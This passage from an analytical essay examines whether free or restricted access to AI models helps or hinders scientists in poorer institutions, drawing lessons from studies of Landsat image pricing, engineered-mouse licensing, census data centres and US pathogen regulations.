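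**Paywalled literature.** Both companies connect their models to literature databases, but these connections do not necessarily include subscriptions to the journals. If a scientist's library cannot pay for a journal, she and the model may have only abstracts to work from. She also has more difficulty checking the model's work. An audit of 2.5 million papers, cited by Castellacci and colleagues, found one fabricated reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023. She can use a free index to check that a paper exists, but she has to read the paper to find out whether it supports the claim.

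Scientists also need training in what the tools can do. Women use AI less than men, and Castellacci and colleagues cite an estimate that differences in familiarity, rather than attitudes, explain about 71 percent of that gap. If the same applies to scientists in places where few colleagues use AI, free accounts alone will not be enough. OpenAI's July offer included training at several levels and access to specialists who could help research groups fit the tools into their work. A department where nobody has used such tools would gain more from this than one where many doctoral students are already experts.

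Many scientists face several of these barriers at once, and addressing only the one that is cheapest to remove helps them little. Free access to a model greatly helps a theoretical physicist in Nairobi who has a good internet connection but no grant. It helps a microbiologist much less if her freezer loses power twice a week, because she has few reliable samples for the model to help her analyse.

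### Has AI narrowed the gap so far?

The argument that AI has helped weaker groups catch up relies mainly on measures of output. In the study of 2.1 million preprints, non-native English speakers had some of the largest increases in output, and in workplace experiments with writing and coding tools, less-skilled workers gained most. Scientists in poorer countries are also keen to use the tools. Castellacci and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 230,000 articles in which authors from the Global South adopted AI writing tools more aggressively than Western authors did.

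In the same analysis, however, Western authors continued to gain more citations, and the visibility of non-Western work rose only modestly. Sceptics use this result to argue that AI has not been an equaliser, but it does not show that AI has widened the gap, and a modest rise is still an improvement. Citations also take years to build up, and AI writing tools have been common only since 2023.

AI can make output more equal as a ratio but less equal in absolute terms. Suppose one group of authors writes 10 papers a year and another writes 2, and AI raises their output by 23.7 and 89.3 percent respectively, the lowest and highest increases in the preprint study. The first group would then write about 12.4 papers a year and the second about 3.8. The ratio would fall from 5 to 3.3, but the difference would grow from 8 papers to 8.6, and a hiring committee that counts papers would still prefer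 the first group.

Publishing more papers may also benefit scientists less than it used to. The preprint study found that among papers written with AI, complex prose went with weaker content, whereas it used to go with stronger content. Editors who can no longer treat fluent English as a sign of careful work will look for other signs, and the author's university is an easy one to use. Non-native speakers who write fluent English with AI would then no longer benefit from that fluency.

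Most of the evidence that AI widens gaps concerns its use in research itself rather than in writing. Scientists who do AI-assisted research get far more citations, and those with larger models publish in better journals, but these scientists may already have been ahead. Castellacci and colleagues add that AI draws research towards data-rich topics, which puts poorer countries at a disadvantage. Many researchers there study local problems with hardly any data, such as a crop disease found in one district, so AI tools help them less even when access is equal.

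These effects were probably small until recently, because few scientists used the models in their research. In 2024 the adoption rate was 34 percent in linguistics and 18 percent in computer science, but 4.6 percent in engineering and between 1 and 3 percent in most other fields. Models have improved a great deal since then, so studies of that period provide little evidence about what happens when only some laboratories can delegate a day's analysis to a model.

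The free schemes offer a good way to measure how much a year of access helps scientists who could not otherwise have paid for it. Because the schemes have more eligible scientists than places, a company could allocate some places by lottery and compare the winners' later papers and citations with the losers', separately for rich and poor countries. OpenAI already reserves the right to combine applicants' data with public data to study how people use ChatGPT.

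## Earlier limits on research materials and data

Until a company runs a lottery of that kind, the best measurements of how access affects scientists come from studies of older research inputs. These studies examined what happened when satellite images became cheaper, when academics could use patented mice more freely, when confidential census data became available closer to economists' offices, and when the US government restricted dangerous pathogens. Only the pathogen rules were meant to prevent misuse by attackers, but the studies of the other three changes have better comparison groups.

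### Cheaper satellite images

The Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972, and scientists use the images to study forests, farming, cities and climate. In 1985 the US government transferred the programme to a private operator. Images then cost $4,400 each, and buyers could not share them. In 1995 the government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free.

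In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (2020), Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan used about 24,000 publications to study the effect of cheaper access to Landsat images. Each Landsat image covers a fixed block of the Earth's surface, about 115 miles on each side. By 1985, clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with many good images and others with few. Cheaper access should matter most where there are plenty of images to buy, so the researchers compared blocks that had above-median coverage with the rest, before and after 1995.

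Relative to other blocks, the number of papers about well-covered blocks roughly tripled, and the number of highly cited papers rose sixfold. The average block had only 0.15 papers a year, and highly cited papers were so rare that the sixfold figure depends on a small number of them. The overall increase remained without the blocks in China, where science was growing quickly anyway. Landsat papers also grew faster than other papers in earth and environmental science.

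Scientists with fewer resources accounted for most of the growth. Publications increased more at universities ranked 50th to 200th in the world than at the top 50, and more in poorer countries than in rich ones. A university ranked 150th in the world is not short of resources, so the comparison between countries is more useful here. Many research centres in Africa, South America and Eastern Europe published with Landsat images for the first time after 1995. Some might have done so without the change, since science was expanding in several of these regions.

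The newcomers also studied different places. Papers by authors who had not used Landsat during the commercial period introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 in papers with at least one experienced author. Newcomers wrote more papers, but each was still 15 percent more likely to introduce a new location. Outside the United States, the new locations were on average 3,196 kilometres from the scientists who studied them. Nagaraj and his co-authors estimate that experienced Landsat users would have had to look 5,799 kilometres away to cover the same places. One of their examples is a Chinese study of a disease spread by freshwater snails in Sichuan, a topic that Western scientists might have ignored. They present the results on study locations as descriptive rather than causal.

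Permission to share Landsat images probably helped poorer scientists more than the price cut did, because one laboratory could buy an image and give it to many others. The price cut alone can't explain why these scientists gained so much. A typical study needed at least six images, which still cost $15,000 after 1995, down from $26,400, and few departments in poor countries could have paid that. Landsat images became free only in 2008, after the period the study covers, and downloads then rose substantially, according to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*.

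### Engineered mice

Medical researchers often work with mice that other scientists have genetically engineered. In the 1990s, intellectual property restrictions limited what academics could do with some of these mice. Late in the decade, NIH reached agreements that loosened these restrictions, but only for certain kinds of mice. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) used the other kinds as a comparison group. They linked engineered mice to scientific papers and measured how later research using the mice changed after the agreements.

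Research on the mice increased significantly after access to them was opened, and most of the increase came from scientists who explored a wider variety of questions. Murray and colleagues' explanation is that academics choose their own research topics, so a tool that anyone may use attracts ideas that its owner would not have pursued. The published version of *Of Mice and Academics* also reports that new researchers entered the field. Scientists did not create fewer new mice, which is evidence against the worry that people stop making tools when they lose control over them.

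The study is stronger evidence about newcomers than about poor institutions, since a scientist who is new to working with a particular mouse may be at a wealthy university such as Harvard. But it suggests a way to help small institutions. NIH obtained better terms for academics as a group, so small colleges did not have to negotiate their own. A research funder could try to do the same with an AI company.

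### Confidential census data

The US Census Bureau holds detailed records that it cannot publish without exposing the people and firms they describe. Some of its restrictions on access resemble a trusted access programme for AI. The bureau vets researchers, approves projects in advance and reviews results before release. By law, it can grant access only if the work benefits its own data programmes. For most of the time that the bureau has offered access, researchers also had to analyse the data in person, at its headquarters near Washington or in a secure research centre with cameras, controlled doors and a Census employee on site.

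The number of centres grew to 31 between 1994 and 2019. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) compared empirical economists whose university gained a centre with similar economists elsewhere. It found signs that geographic fairness had partly determined where and when centres opened. Universities that were already improving were no more likely to get one.

A centre on campus increased economists' use of the confidential data by 116 to 118 percent of the sample average. Economists without one could have travelled to another city or worked with someone who had access, but evidently many did not. Those with a local centre also published about 18 percent more papers in top-ranked outlets, and policy documents cited their work more often. The results were similar when Nagaraj and Tranchero compared these economists with theorists at the same university, who had little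 use for the data.

Some economists benefited from the data without using it themselves. They read their colleagues' findings, moved to related topics and adopted similar methods. Economists in departments where nobody used the data did not benefit in this way, so an institution without access can miss these indirect benefits as well as the data.

Nagaraj and Tranchero find that distance from a centre is a bigger obstacle for researchers at less prestigious institutions or with fewer resources. In a follow-up, *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026) report that most users are established researchers at prestigious institutions. This could happen even with unbiased vetting, because host universities often share a centre's operating costs and researchers elsewhere need money and time to travel. Established economists may also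 be more interested in the data, so the access rules probably do not explain the whole pattern.

Data providers can protect privacy without requiring researchers to attend in person. Several countries, particularly in northern Europe, let vetted researchers connect remotely, sometimes with a device that checks their identity biometrically. The Census Bureau began a remote-access trial in 2019 and expanded it during the COVID-19 pandemic, too late to affect the study. Hosted AI models are already accessed remotely, so distance should be a much smaller problem for their users.

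### US rules on dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a US culture collection. He used a fake laboratory letterhead that gave his home address. Morse (2015) writes in *Pathogen Security* that no law prohibited Harris from obtaining the bacteria, and that Harris eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 with a law that led laboratories to register if they sent or received listed pathogens.

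After someone mailed anthrax spores to several targets in 2001, killing five people, Congress passed two stricter laws. From 2002 laboratories had to register any listed pathogen they possessed, and scientists needed a government background check to work with one. The laws barred certain people outright, including nationals of countries the US government considers sponsors of terrorism, unless they were permanent US residents.

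In 2010, Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published the main attempt to measure the effect. They compared research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover, as a control. The table uses their figures for papers per million dollars, as Morse reports them.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by |
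|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (not restricted) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, although no new rules applied to it. If the same general trend affected the restricted organisms, the cost of research rose beyond that trend by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

The number of papers published each year on the restricted organisms rose markedly, because funding rose even faster than the cost per paper. The predicted concentration of research did not happen. Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, said there had been no mass exodus of scientists and no sign of "gatekeeper" institutions, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010). More institutions took part than before, and new scientists entered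 the field, although many soon left. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

The effect on collaboration was mixed. Work with foreign scientists declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. Researchers interviewed by Dias and colleagues said their partnerships had survived but working together had become slower and more tedious. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* quotes Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist who had needed about a month to get clearance for a high-security laboratory in 1998. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months. Her group had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany that was taken from an American soldier who had died of the infection. Some of these delays came from Army rules or other countries' laws.

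The cause of the gap between anthrax and *Klebsiella* research is uncertain because the government tightened the rules and sharply increased biodefence funding at almost the same time, in response to the same attacks. Comparison with *Klebsiella* can reveal trends that affected all microbiology, but *Klebsiella* researchers did not share in the biodefence money, so the gap includes the effects of both the rules and the funding. New funding alone can raise the cost per paper, for example if laboratories spend it on buildings and staff several years before they publish.

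Morse adds that the researchers did not account for the kind of work involved. Animal experiments in high-security laboratories are expensive, and the prices of laboratory animals were rising. Universities had also begun asking scientists to pay more of their salaries from grants, though this should have affected *Klebsiella* research too. Morse worked for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the programme, and had co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, so he had a reason to defend the rules, but his objections are sound.

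The funding could also have hidden some concentration, because without it small institutions might have left the field instead of joining it. Dias and colleagues still found an influx of new scientists after controlling for funding, but that control is weak because the rules and the money arrived together and affected the same laboratories.

Later evidence suggests that many academic institutions, public health laboratories and veterinary laboratories gave up their registration, and that security costs were a major reason. This evidence comes from *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), for which Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed scientists, safety officers, companies and public laboratories about the rules, particularly the changes made in 2012 and 2017.

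Some laboratories bore much more of the cost than others. Contract research companies passed it on to clients, and ultimately to the government. Laboratories with military funding often had the required security already. Public health and veterinary laboratories mostly had to pay for it themselves, often in old buildings. Background and suitability checks for the most dangerous pathogens could cost more than $2,000 a person. A university could limit this expense by giving only a few people access, but a public laboratory where everyone shared the same rooms might have had to vet nearly all its staff.

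Background checks took longer for foreign and visiting scientists, and some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because they could not afford to pay them while they waited for clearance. Several institutions ended or greatly reduced their programmes for visiting scientists, which had been one of the main ways for researchers at small institutions to use better-equipped laboratories.

Berger and colleagues interviewed a limited number of people and did not try to measure how common each problem was. They also note that most earlier studies do not separate the effects of the rules from those of changes in funding. But a laboratory director who says the institution closed its programme because of security costs gives direct evidence of a cause, which publication counts cannot provide.

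These interviews are compatible with the findings of Dias and colleagues, because their 2010 study came before the stricter requirements of 2012 and 2017. A laboratory that stopped keeping pathogens could also still appear on papers if it hired a contractor or worked with a registered partner, so a count of institutions on papers would show no loss even though fewer places could do the experiments.

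The rules may have prevented some harm. Laboratories reported no thefts of restricted pathogens between 2004 and 2010, and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. But there are no good records from before the rules for comparison, and someone with training could collect many of the pathogens from nature. Still, in a survey that Morse cites, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that these pathogens should be regulated.

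Vetting also has limits. Bruce Ivins, who the FBI concluded sent the anthrax letters, worked at the Army's infectious disease institute for 30 years, so vetting based on an institution's reputation would not have excluded him.

### How far the results apply to AI

Three of the four studies measured the effects of easing access, not restricting it. This difference matters less than it seems, because most restrictions on AI withhold a new model that outsiders have never had, so an excluded scientist is in much the same position as an economist whose university has no census centre.

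The tripling of Landsat papers, which by definition require Landsat images, overstates what an individual scientist gained, because someone who could not afford images in 1990 may have written about something else. The census study counted economists' publications in top outlets whether or not they used the data. A local centre more than doubled use of the data but increased those publications by only 18 percent. Scientists can write almost any paper without AI, so restricting access to a model probably also affects their total output much less than their use of the model.

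AI models also have far more uses than any of these inputs. A historian has no use for an Ebola sample but may use a chatbot every day. Banning access by country or nationality therefore affects far more research than a rule on pathogens could, while a narrow restriction leaves most uses open.

Restricting AI models may affect scientists less than these earlier limits did, because substitutes appear quickly. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months, whereas nobody outside the Census Bureau could recreate its records, and Landsat had no competitors until the early 1990s. However, open-weight models may be little help in dangerous biology, so the pathogen rules are a better guide to what virologists will experience than to what chemists or physicists will.

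An AI company can also restrict individual requests, which is impossible with a vial of bacteria. A laboratory that kept even one restricted pathogen had to secure the room and vet its staff, and these fixed costs were hardest on laboratories that rarely needed it. A microbiologist who occasionally has a question about anthrax can ask a public model and, at worst, get a weaker answer from a fallback model.

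Accidentally breaking a rule is also usually less serious with AI. In a survey of 198 scientists who worked with dangerous pathogens, only 16 percent were moderately or highly stressed about injury or death, but nearly two-thirds were that stressed about unknowingly breaking a rule, according to Social Science Space's *Scared Straight* (2016). Violating the pathogen laws could lead to prison. A false positive from an AI classifier is annoying, but few people will leave their field because of one.

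Getting vetted to use an AI model costs an institution less than securing a laboratory, because the AI company keeps the dangerous item on its own computers. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported early estimates that the pathogen rules would cost each institution between $23,400 and $730,400 in one year. A small biology department that applies for access to such a model mainly spends staff time. But OpenAI's conditions for GPT-Rosalind, which include controls against misuse by insiders, resemble the personnel checks that led some laboratories to give up pathogens. If AI companies add similar requirements, small institutions may give up access for the same reasons.

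Proposed limits on pathogen data fall between the two cases. They would require secure computing but no physical containment, and researchers might have no substitute for new measurements of a dangerous virus.

Restricting AI could set scientists back more than earlier limits did, because delays do more harm when the restricted tool improves quickly. A virologist who waited nine months for clearance in 2010 could still study the same virus afterwards. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 another 69 days later. If vetting had taken six months from Fable 5's release, competitors with access would have used two newer versions in the meantime. The harm would be limited if one approval covered all later models, but it would recur if Anthropic vetted applicants again for each release.

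Extra funding may also do less to offset restrictions on AI. After 2001, biodefence money gave institutions a strong reason to accept the new rules. AI companies offer scientists free accounts, but most come with the usual restrictions, and few scientists qualify for sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind. The 2010 study found no gatekeeper institutions, but that is therefore only weak reassurance about AI.

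Terms that forbid sharing could be especially harmful to poorer scientists. Landsat's commercial operator prohibited buyers from passing on images, and use spread widely after the ban ended in 1995. OpenAI similarly bans sharing GPT-Rosalind, for the good security reason that sharing would defeat the vetting. Scientists without access then depend on finding a collaborator who has it, and the census study suggests that many will not find one or will not try. But asking a colleague to run a query is much easier than travelling to a census centre, so the loss should be smaller with AI.

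The effect on research topics is harder to predict. Cheaper Landsat satellite images and freer use of mice both led to more varied research, partly because newcomers brought their own questions, but AI use has so far been associated with a narrower range of topics. If every laboratory gained access to the same model, some would use it on neglected local problems, while others would use it on well-documented problems that many researchers already study. Access is most likely to broaden research, as it did with Landsat, where newcomers have both an unusual question and the data to answer it. A West African laboratory with its own collection of Lassa virus sequences would be one example.
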